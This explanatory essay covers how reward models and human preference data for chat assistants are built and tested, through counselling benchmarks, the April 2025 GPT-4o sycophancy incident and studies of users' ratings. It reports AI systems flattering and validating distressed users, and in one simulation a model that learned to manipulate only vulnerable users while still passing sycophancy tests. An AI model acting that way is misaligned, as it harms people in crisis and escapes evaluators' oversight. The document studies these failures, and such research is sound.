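FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, studied moral choices in which people could profit from someone else's pain. Each participant received £20 and met a stranger, who was secretly working with the researchers. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken or prevent an electric shock to the stranger, and then watched a prerecorded video of the stranger's hand. Participants could keep the money they had left, multiplied by a random number up to ten, for a maximum of £200.

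The 20 people who did this kept an average of £12.52 of their £20, and all of them kept something. A different group of 26 people read a short description of the situation and imagined keeping an average of £1.53. A model fitted to these imagined choices would have predicted that almost everyone pays to prevent the shocks. In a separate survey, 74% of 88 people also predicted wrongly, expecting participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

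The roughly eightfold difference exaggerates the effect of real stakes, because the written question was much cruder than the task. It asked whether people would keep their £20 or spend it to stop the shocks, whereas participants in the real task could compromise, for instance by paying 40p in each round to reduce the shock. The average and spread of the written answers are consistent with two of the 26 people keeping all £20 and the rest keeping nothing.

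In a second experiment, fifteen people met the stranger, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the stranger's shocks were imaginary. The amount they kept did not differ significantly from the amount kept in the real task. With groups this small, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but the result suggests that much of the original gap came from the sparse description rather than the lack of real consequences. Imagined choices might be useful training data if the situation is presented in enough detail.

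The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted that the shocks were real, and the remaining participants reported little disbelief. The groups also differed because people in the real task had signed up for a study of economic decisions, while those in the written version imagined a psychology experiment. That might have encouraged the first group to think about money, though FeldmanHall and colleagues doubt that it could explain such a large gap.

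### From the surveys to a real kidney

The participants in the kidney surveys were laypeople, and their answers didn't affect who received a kidney. They earned $1 for the whole survey in the first study and $12 an hour in the 2026 one. The surveys therefore show how consistently people answer questions about imaginary patients and how well models predict those answers, but not what a surgeon or a member of an allocation committee would choose when a real patient will be turned down. Keswani and colleagues note that medical professionals may decide differently. They also didn't record participants' emotions, so stress or distress could have caused some of the changes in their answers undetected.

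The experiments with shocks and meals are reasons to expect a difference, but we can't infer its size or direction from them. The choice between mice is closer to kidney allocation than the choice between money and a stranger's pain, because someone who allocates a kidney has no money of their own at stake.

Even if real choices differ from hypothetical ones, an allocation rule need not copy the real ones. Few people would want an AI system to learn from FeldmanHall's participants that it is acceptable to let a stranger suffer pain for a few pounds. Their hypothetical answers predicted their behaviour badly but were arguably a better moral standard. The same could be true of kidney choices if meeting patients led people to favour the most likeable ones. If it instead made people notice something relevant they had overlooked, their real choices would deserve more weight.

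In a later experiment by Bostyn and other colleagues, participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. An early version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, describes 438 participants. In the newer version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, responses to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted the real choices, a more encouraging result than the one with mice. Each participant faced the decision twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to share the harm more fairly among the three people.

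A measure of response stability would count those people as inconsistent, although they had a clear reason to switch. A Bradley–Terry model with one fixed score per patient can't represent that reason, because its scores don't depend on who lost out last time. In a kidney exchange, the model would favour the same kind of patient in every tie, though some survey participants might have wanted the next kidney to go to someone else. To learn that preference, the model would need data from surveys that tell participants who received the previous kidney.

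## Chat reward models tested on counselling conversations

A kidney allocation model scores patients described by a few traits, whereas a reward model for a chat assistant has to score free text, such as a reply to someone who fears that other people are trying to poison them. Researchers have tested chat reward models directly on thousands of counselling replies. But onlookers, and often other AI systems, decided which replies were better, rather than the clients themselves.

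### GPT-4o as the judge of counselling replies

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, introduced PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,700 pairs of replies to counselling clients. They gathered 26,483 client messages from public collections, on subjects from anxiety and grief to trouble at work. For each message, they picked four of 20 language models at random and told each to answer as a psychotherapist. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the researchers wrote with experts in social work and psychiatry:

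- empathy
- relevance to the client's own situation
- clarity and brevity
- absence of harmful or upsetting content
- encouragement to explore thoughts and feelings
- support for the client's autonomy and confidence
- fit with the client's stage of change, such as being undecided or having already made changes

A reply's score is the average of its seven ratings. Suppose the four replies to one message score 4.6, 4.3, 3.9 and 3.1. The training data include every pair at least one point apart, so the first and second replies each form a pair with the fourth. The test data include only the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each message, and only if they are at least one point apart. Nearly 30% of the messages set aside for testing had no such pair, so the test leaves out messages whose replies GPT-4o rated similarly.

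Two professional psychotherapists then judged 200 of the pairs and agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One chose the same reply as GPT-4o in 184 pairs and the other in 170, an average of 88.5%. GPT-4o could match only one therapist on each of the 26 pairs where they disagreed, so its average was fairly close to the highest possible, 93.5%. Agreement would probably be lower on replies closer in quality.

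The data provide little evidence about emergencies. Only 529 of the messages (2%) concern self-harm, domestic violence or eating disorders, so a reward model could misjudge all of them and still score about 98% overall. The researchers also discarded messages shorter than 100 characters, which excludes people who type only a few words in a panic.

### General and specialised reward models

Zhang and colleagues tested three reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a general test of such models. They also trained their own Bradley–Terry models, some on PsyCoPref and others on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's general dataset, whose compilers had removed harmful content.

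The table gives two measures of the models' stated probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PsyCoPref test pairs | Calibration error (points) | Brier score |
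| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 57.9% | 33.1 | 0.379 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | 69.2% | 12.3 | 0.229 |
| Nemotron Reward, 70 billion | 87.3% | 4.0 | 0.102 |
| Llama, 3 billion, trained on HelpSteer2 | 81.6% | 4.4 | 0.120 |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained on HelpSteer2 | 81.7% | 1.9 | 0.128 |
| Llama, 3 billion, trained on PsyCoPref | 98.1% | 5.0 | 0.014 |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained on PsyCoPref | 97.8% | 4.5 | 0.016 |

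The smaller Skywork model was right 58% of the time, little better than guessing. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was 91%. Its Brier score was worse than it would have been if the model had always answered 50%.

Unfamiliar subject matter cannot fully explain this failure. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 had not learned from PsyCoPref either, yet it reached 82% and was well calibrated. An ordinary Llama chat model of the same size reached 80% when the researchers asked it which reply was better. Something in the Skywork model's training apparently made it worse at this task than the kind of language model it was built on.

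The specialised models were right about 98% of the time, and their calibration error was about five points. Most of that error is harmless underconfidence, because a model that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most two points on average.

However, accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o, and 98% is more than the therapists managed with each other. If a specialised model's errors are unrelated to the therapists' disagreements with GPT-4o, it would match a therapist's choice in

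0.98 × 0.885 + 0.02 × 0.115 = 87%

of pairs. The same calculation gives 79% for Nemotron. But Nemotron and the therapists may have disagreed with GPT-4o about the same replies, in which case Nemotron could predict therapists as well as the specialised models do. Scoring the reward models against the therapists' own 200 choices would have given a direct answer, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

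### Replies with planted mistakes

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, avoids relying on GPT-4o's ratings by treating the counsellor's reply as the better one. It uses 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which clients learn to question unhelpful thoughts. Some cases were real and others simulated, and each ran for six sessions. Language models wrote the worse replies, under instructions to include a subtle failing that therapy clients have complained about, such as not listening. Three licensed CBT practitioners judged 200 pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

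Sixteen reward models and model judges (language models told to pick the better reply) chose the counsellor's reply in 65% to 86% of pairs. The best agreed with the benchmark about as often as the practitioner who agreed with it least. Six of the stronger models averaged about 86% when the worse reply showed obvious misbehaviour, such as judging the client, and about 79% when it reflected a harmful effect of treatment, such as loss of hope.

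When the models had to prefer the counsellor's reply to four flawed ones, their accuracy fell to between 40% and 73%. A drop is expected, because four comparisons give a model four chances to make a mistake. If the best model's 86% accuracy on pairs applied independently to each comparison, it would get all four right 56% of the time, and it actually did so 67% of the time. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as a sign that tests on pairs overstate how well reward models would do in practice, but it is not evidence of a further weakness. It does matter to a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several replies.

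In the benchmark, the better reply always comes from the original case and the worse one from a language model, so a reward model's preference for one style of writing can raise or lower its score even if it detects none of the planted mistakes.

### How far experts agree

The therapists and CBT practitioners agreed fairly often, but they were comparing replies chosen or written to differ in quality. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much less agreement among three certified psychiatrists who rated 360 replies from four AI models to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute session to practise using it, and they rated eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, on five-point scales.

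The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities rated, and values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement.

These figures are not directly comparable with the therapists' 87%. The lowest correlation was for whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist, who wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, gave 92% of replies a 2. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A steady difference in strictness lowers the correlation, but it doesn't affect which of two replies an expert prefers. The replies in this study may also have been closer in quality than PsyCoPref's pairs, which were deliberately far apart. That would leave less real variation for the psychiatrists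 to agree on.

The experts differed in their priorities as well as their strictness. In interviews, one psychiatrist said the first question was whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. They might well choose differently between a cautious reply and a warm one. Even if every expert was calm, a reward model fitted to both sets of choices would learn a compromise, just as one fitted to the choices of calm and stressed people would.

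The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where their ratings were on average 0.60 points from the group's mean. They disagreed least about replies on ADHD, where the average was 0.46 points. Disagreement among experts may therefore limit how well a model can predict their ratings more in the most dangerous conversations than in others, although the difference is small and three psychiatrists can't represent the profession.

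Model judges often agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two human raters gave counselling replies exactly the same score 74% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 matched one of them 79% of the time and the other 90%. This doesn't necessarily make Gemini a better judge than either rater, since scores that fall between theirs can produce the same result. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement between a model judge and clinicians. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that model judges broadly track human ratings but give inflated scores. This doesn't affect a comparison between two replies if both scores are inflated equally, but it could make an unsafe assistant look acceptable.

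### Unfamiliar replies and learned shortcuts

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested how coverage shift alone affects a reward model in an early study of text summaries, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a model that judged English summaries of English texts and translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Translation should rarely change which summary is better, so people's preferences stay the same while the material becomes unfamiliar to the model.

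| Material in a foreign language | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Texts only | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Accuracy fell in every case, but calibration got worse only when the summaries were unfamiliar. When LeVine and colleagues replaced, added or deleted random words, the reward model was most overconfident about lightly scrambled summaries. With heavy scrambling, its confidence fell along with its accuracy. If the same holds for counselling, a reply that looks almost normal is riskier than a very strange one. But the experiment used a single older model, and the HelpSteer2 models show that a reward model can stay well calibrated on counselling replies.

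Training an assistant with a reward model can also cause distribution shift, because it changes the replies that the reward model has to score. Dou, Liu and colleagues found in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* that as training went on, a reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different replies to the same prompt. A counselling reward model could therefore pass a test before the assistant's training begins and become much less useful by the end.

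*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) looks at what reward models learn instead of the reasons behind people's choices. The researchers trained a small reward model 25 times on different samples of two general datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each comparison, they measured how much more probability the model gave to the person's choice when that comparison was in its training data. For example, if the model gave that choice an average probability of 90% with the comparison included and 60% without it, the 30-point difference measures how much the model had memorised.

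The reward model predicted most unseen comparisons correctly, but it relied on rough rules that often fit people's choices, such as favouring the longer reply or the one that does what the user asked. It did worse on unseen comparisons in which the person had chosen a brief reply or a refusal. In PRISM, where 21 chat models wrote the replies, the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which chat model had written them. The reward model predicted strong preferences better than weak ones on comparisons in its training data, but hardly any better on unseen ones. These findings are associations, so they don't prove that any one feature caused the errors.

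Reward models' tendency to favour compliance matters in medical conversations. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks how to perform an appendectomy on their spouse at home. Reward models trained without counselling data often preferred replies that complied with such requests, while those also trained on PsyCoPref preferred a sympathetic but firm refusal. Calm judges can supply this kind of data because most people would agree, whatever their mood, that the instructions are dangerous.

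The results of Verhoeven and colleagues also raise a doubt about PsyCoPref's 98%. The same 20 language models wrote its training and test replies, and GPT-4o favoured replies from some of those models much more often than replies from others. A reward model could do well on the test partly by recognising which model wrote each reply.

There is good evidence that the specialised models learned more than this. Zhang and colleagues had one of them rank eight replies from the same Llama model, so differences in authorship could not affect the ranking. They then trained Llama to prefer the highest-ranked replies to the lowest-ranked ones, and repeated the process. Llama's win rate against GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 29% to 87%. The two psychotherapists also preferred the trained model's replies overall. Length explains some of the improvement, because the win rate was 77% when replies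 had to be about as long as GPT-4o's. The therapists also found the unrestricted replies less clear.

### Comfort, agreement and advice

A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't account for people who send the same message but want different tones. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, found that people's preferences between AI-written replies to dilemmas varied with their demographic background and level of empathy. Features such as tentative phrasing helped predict the differences between groups. These are correlations across people, so they don't show whether one person's preferred tone changes from day to day.

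Data from one group of people can also predict another group's choices poorly. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward model did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a later recruitment round. They didn't differ from other users in their English or the topics they discussed, so the researchers suspect that how the dataset was put together played a part.

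In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The friend and therapist versions were both more soothing than the default, but they differed in a way that is easy to overlook. The friend more often endorsed the user's view of what had happened or who was to blame, while the therapist more often suggested another way to see it.

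The researchers then showed 94 American adults a selection of these posts and replies. The adults rated the friend's replies at 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's at 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, a negligible difference. They also missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Endorsement is hard to identify, since even those two raters agreed only moderately about it. Still, a reward model fitted to ratings like these would have little basis for scoring the two styles differently.

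The chat model gave more soothing and more endorsement to posts that vented than to posts that asked for advice, so its replies vary with the situation. That doesn't show that people who are venting want more endorsement. The adults were judging replies to strangers' posts, and someone who has just had a fight with their partner might rate the same replies very differently.

### Coverage shift or a change in preferences

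The PsyCoPref results show roughly how much of the measured failure more data can fix. Adding PsyCoPref to HelpSteer2 raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 81.7% to 97.5%. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training pairs, accuracy was 85.5% when all the pairs came from HelpSteer2 and 95.8% when half came from PsyCoPref. The model trained on mixed data also scored slightly higher on RewardBench (89.6% against 88.8%), so adding the counselling pairs didn't reduce its general ability. Training on PsyCoPref alone lowered RewardBench accuracy to 74.5%.

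Coverage shift does not explain all of the missing 10 to 16 points, because the judge changed as well as the subject, from the people who annotated HelpSteer2 to GPT-4o with its seven principles. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning GPT-4o's standards. Measuring coverage shift alone would require the same judges for both kinds of conversation.

State-dependent preference can't explain any of this gap, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test pairs, and the data didn't include the clients' own choices. The same is true of PRMB, whose labels come from the counsellors' replies. The failures measured on these benchmarks are therefore a mixture of coverage shift, changes in standards and learned shortcuts. Any effect of distress on clients' preferences would be additional, and these studies can't measure it.

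That effect could be large without changing a benchmark score. Like the earlier model fitted mostly to calm people's choices, a reward model fitted to onlookers' choices can be perfectly calibrated on those choices and still be wrong about what distressed clients prefer. Correcting it would require choices made by distressed clients.

Whether a reward model should match those choices is a separate question. PsyCoPref's principles describe what a good counsellor should do, which includes helping clients examine their feelings. If distressed clients prefer to hear that they are right, a model built on those principles will predict their choices badly, but it may still be a better guide for training an assistant. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that training an assistant to be too agreeable is a real danger.

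But professional judgement can't simply replace clients' preferences, because professionals disagree and a client who dislikes a reply may stop asking for help. Chi and colleagues also note that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly. A therapist or a reward model may not be able to tell whether that is the case from the client's message alone.

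## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and users in distress

The labels in the counselling benchmarks came from people outside the conversations, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from a chat assistant's own users, some of whom are in distress when they give them. In April 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the new version within days because it was too flattering and agreeable.

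### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements.

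OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, blaming too much attention to short-term feedback, and followed it with a longer account three days later. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement.

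*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, attributes the failure to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI more cautiously says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift, and it calls its whole explanation an early assessment. In its two posts, OpenAI doesn't give the weights of the training signals or compare the update with a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

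The checks before release mostly favoured the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. But the measures in these A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up was likely to do well whether or not its replies were good for users.

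Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none explicitly reported. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test required for launch measured it. The safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but were designed mostly to detect harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

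### How ordinary approval can reward a harmful reply

Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points

With 60% of the weight on the main signal, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points. Training now favours flattery, although neither signal's own scores have changed. (These numbers are invented.)

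Most of the ratings behind the thumbs signal come from ordinary chats. People who share a poem or a business idea may be more likely to press thumbs up if the reply praises it, and a reward model fitted to their ratings will give agreement a higher score. If a frightened user then writes that relatives are plotting against them, a reply that agrees may also get a high score because it resembles the replies that praised the poem or business idea.

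Averaging makes this hard to notice. Suppose agreement benefits a user in an ordinary chat by 0.1 points and costs a user in crisis 20 points, and one chat in 1,000 involves a crisis. The average effect is

0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 20 = +0.08

Even a reward signal that measured benefit perfectly would therefore favour agreement if the model could not tell the two kinds of chat apart. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a much cruder measure, because a user can give a reply only one thumbs down, even if it did 200 times as much damage as another.

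An A/B test has the same weakness. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such users. If each user rated one reply and all seven switched from approval to disapproval, the overall approval rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points.

OpenAI's account supports only part of this explanation.

| Step | Basis |
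| --- | --- |
| Thumbs data became an additional reward signal | OpenAI confirmed it |
| The combined changes weakened the main reward signal | OpenAI's early assessment |
| User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies | OpenAI stated it without figures |
| The updated model validated doubts and reinforced negative emotions | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Approval in ordinary chats raised the scores of agreeable replies to people in crisis | Inference |
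| The average rating concealed the harm to people in crisis | Inference |

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that the inferred steps are predictable. If labels reward affirmation, a model will learn to treat emotional support and agreement with the user's beliefs as the same thing. It cites reports of frightened users whose assistant kept affirming their interpretation of events instead of offering a mundane one. These cases support the argument but don't measure how often the problem occurs.

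### Do people approve of replies that mislead them?

The closest evidence on users' own ratings concerns Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each one by whether it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. For all three risks, users gave a thumbs-up more often to interactions classified as moderate or severe than to the average interaction. Distorted beliefs usually came from Claude validating something the user already thought, such as a story about being under surveillance.

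Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users can therefore penalise harm they recognise, but those who have come to believe something false have no reason to press thumbs down.

These findings are only associations. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody rated an alternative reply, so a user may have liked the company or the practical help and only tolerated the validation. People who rate chats may also differ from those who don't.

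Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model with 360 prompts they generated to tempt an assistant into confirming a doubtful claim or deciding for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies chose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. This reward model evidently lacked the strong bias that the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it also did little to filter out disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial and the language model that graded the replies was noisy, so the result is only a rough guide to real chats.

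In an earlier simulation, Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). When these users gave high ratings to responses that encouraged harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In another version, only 2% of the users gave such ratings. The model learned to recognise these users from hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and behaved properly with everyone else.

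The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. It does show that the harm can be limited to a minority of users. GPT-4o flattered users broadly, which probably helped people notice the problem within days. A model that flattered only vulnerable users would affect fewer people but might go undetected for much longer. In the simulation, the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests.

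### How common emotional and crisis chats are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* cites a figure of 800 million weekly users from around that time. Together, these figures imply that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 1.2 million had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 1.2 million showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group.

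Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) gives a second estimate, based on about 4.5 million conversations. It counts chats in which people sought coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay or advice about relationships. Most of these people were not in crisis. Sharma and colleagues used a narrower category, severe vulnerability, in their separate sample of 1.5 million Claude chats from December 2025.

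| Source | What it counts | Estimated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI | Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |
| Anthropic | Chats motivated by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% of conversations |
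| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% of conversations |

Shares of users and shares of conversations are not comparable. If 2.9% of conversations are emotional and they are spread randomly across users, someone who has ten conversations a week has a 25% chance of having at least one emotional conversation that week. If a few people account for most of the emotional conversations, the share of users who have one is much smaller. Anthropic did not analyse its data by user, so either could be true.

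The crisis figures are also sensitive to small errors in detection. If 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will produce more false alarms than correct detections. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

Because these rates are so low, random samples of ordinary ratings are nearly useless for learning what people in crisis want. The developer in the earlier example had about 500 comparisons from stressed people among 10,000, but a random sample of 10,000 ChatGPT messages would contain only about one that suggests psychosis or mania. A developer has to search for these conversations or get judgements about them from someone else.

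### Clinicians' standards in place of thumbs

OpenAI had more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors write ideal replies, rate the replies of different models or advise on its approach. It then updated GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August, and reported three kinds of improvement.

| Type of conversation | Fall in failing replies in recent traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards on hard test cases, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
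| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

All of these figures come from the company, and the clinicians' are the most modest. Yet the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which should have made the improvement look larger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already claimed that the first GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o did. If that reduction and the later 65% applied to the same conversations, the combined fall would be

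1 − 0.75 × 0.35 = 74%

instead of 39%. The clinicians judged especially difficult conversations, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used its own detailed definitions of a good reply both to train the model and to measure it. A model can improve more on such a standard than in the judgement of an expert reading the reply afresh.

The choice of test cases probably exaggerates the improvement as well. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 20% of cases, but not all the same ones. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would fail every time and the second perhaps 20% of the time. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, and the company warns that error rates on the tests don't represent normal traffic.

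Clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They would have agreed 50% of the time if each had called half the replies undesirable at random. Their judgement is therefore informative, but they still disagreed on about a quarter of replies.

OpenAI's new standards also deliberately depart from users' wishes. In one example, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The recommended reply acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. The user might well have preferred a reply that confirmed the belief, but few clinicians would want a model to give one.

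### Later results

Sycophancy remained a problem in 2026. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier to examine about 38,000 chats in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. Claude may have given in under pressure, as Anthropic believes, but contentious subjects could also produce both more pushback and more sycophancy.

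Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations about relationships, and had another copy of Claude judge the replies against its written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests on relationship guidance. Those tests continued real chats in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so they too may favour newer models. Many other things changed between the two versions, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much the new training data contributed.

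OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, an area the company had earlier said it needed to strengthen, but it gives no new failure rates. Chi and colleagues independently studied a later model, GPT-5.6, but they used ordinary Reddit posts, so they did not test how the model handles emergencies.

### What distressed users' ratings would reveal

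The April episode is good evidence that users' approval can be a poor guide to their interests in a deployed product, because OpenAI judged the update harmful after test users had liked it. But neither of the company's posts reports how people in distress rated the replies.

If distressed users gave flattering replies a thumbs up, the reward signal may have predicted their approval correctly, and the mistake was to treat approval as the goal. Training on more of their ratings would then make the model worse. If they gave a thumbs down, the signal failed to predict what they wanted, and the much larger number of satisfied users hid the failure. In that case, their ratings would be the data the model lacked. To find out which happened, researchers would need to know how distressed users rated both the flattering reply and a franker one.

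## Changing how people are asked for their preferences

Developers can ask people what they prefer with a thumbs-up button. They can also reword the question, teach raters what to consider, or ask them again the next day. These changes to elicitation, the procedure for asking, can produce answers that fit a preference model better, but they may do so by changing the answers people would otherwise have given.

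### Two rules for judging a path

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested such changes with a simple computer game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move subtracts points, coins add points, reaching the destination adds 50 points, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. After learning these rules, participants compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

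To learn the value of coins and moves from these choices, a model needs an assumption about how people judge a path. The most common assumption is partial return, which means that people add up the points earned along the path. An alternative is regret, the number of points the path gives up compared with the best possible play:

regret = best possible total from the start − (points so far + best possible points from the end of the path)

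This version of the formula applies when every move has a predictable result. Under either assumption, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two paths into a probability of choosing one over the other.

Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, and each coin adds 1 point and can be collected once. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins. Path B goes three moves towards the destination.

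| | Path A | Path B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points so far | −1 | −3 |
| Best possible points from there | 41 | 47 |
| Best possible total | 40 | 44 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Under partial return, path A leads by 2 points and 88% of people should choose it. Under regret, path B leads by 4 points and 98% should choose it. If people judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the fitted model will get the value of coins wrong. The points so far on the two paths differ only by the two coins, so the model must give coins a negative value to explain why most people chose B.

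Most training of chat assistants compares single replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the difference between the rules largely disappears there. The difference could matter for whole conversations. For instance, an assistant might spend three messages comforting someone with chest pain, or spend them persuading the person to call a doctor. A rater who judges only the messages so far may prefer the comforting conversation, while one who considers where each conversation is heading may prefer the one about calling a doctor.

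### Showing numbers, training people and rewording the question

The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen rule. In the first, they showed each path's points or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the numbers. This was a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew the correct values would not need to learn them.

In the second, they taught people to calculate the relevant quantity and had them practise choosing by it. They then asked this group which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, and asked the control group which path they preferred. A follow-up gave people the same training, then tested them on a different game, set in space.

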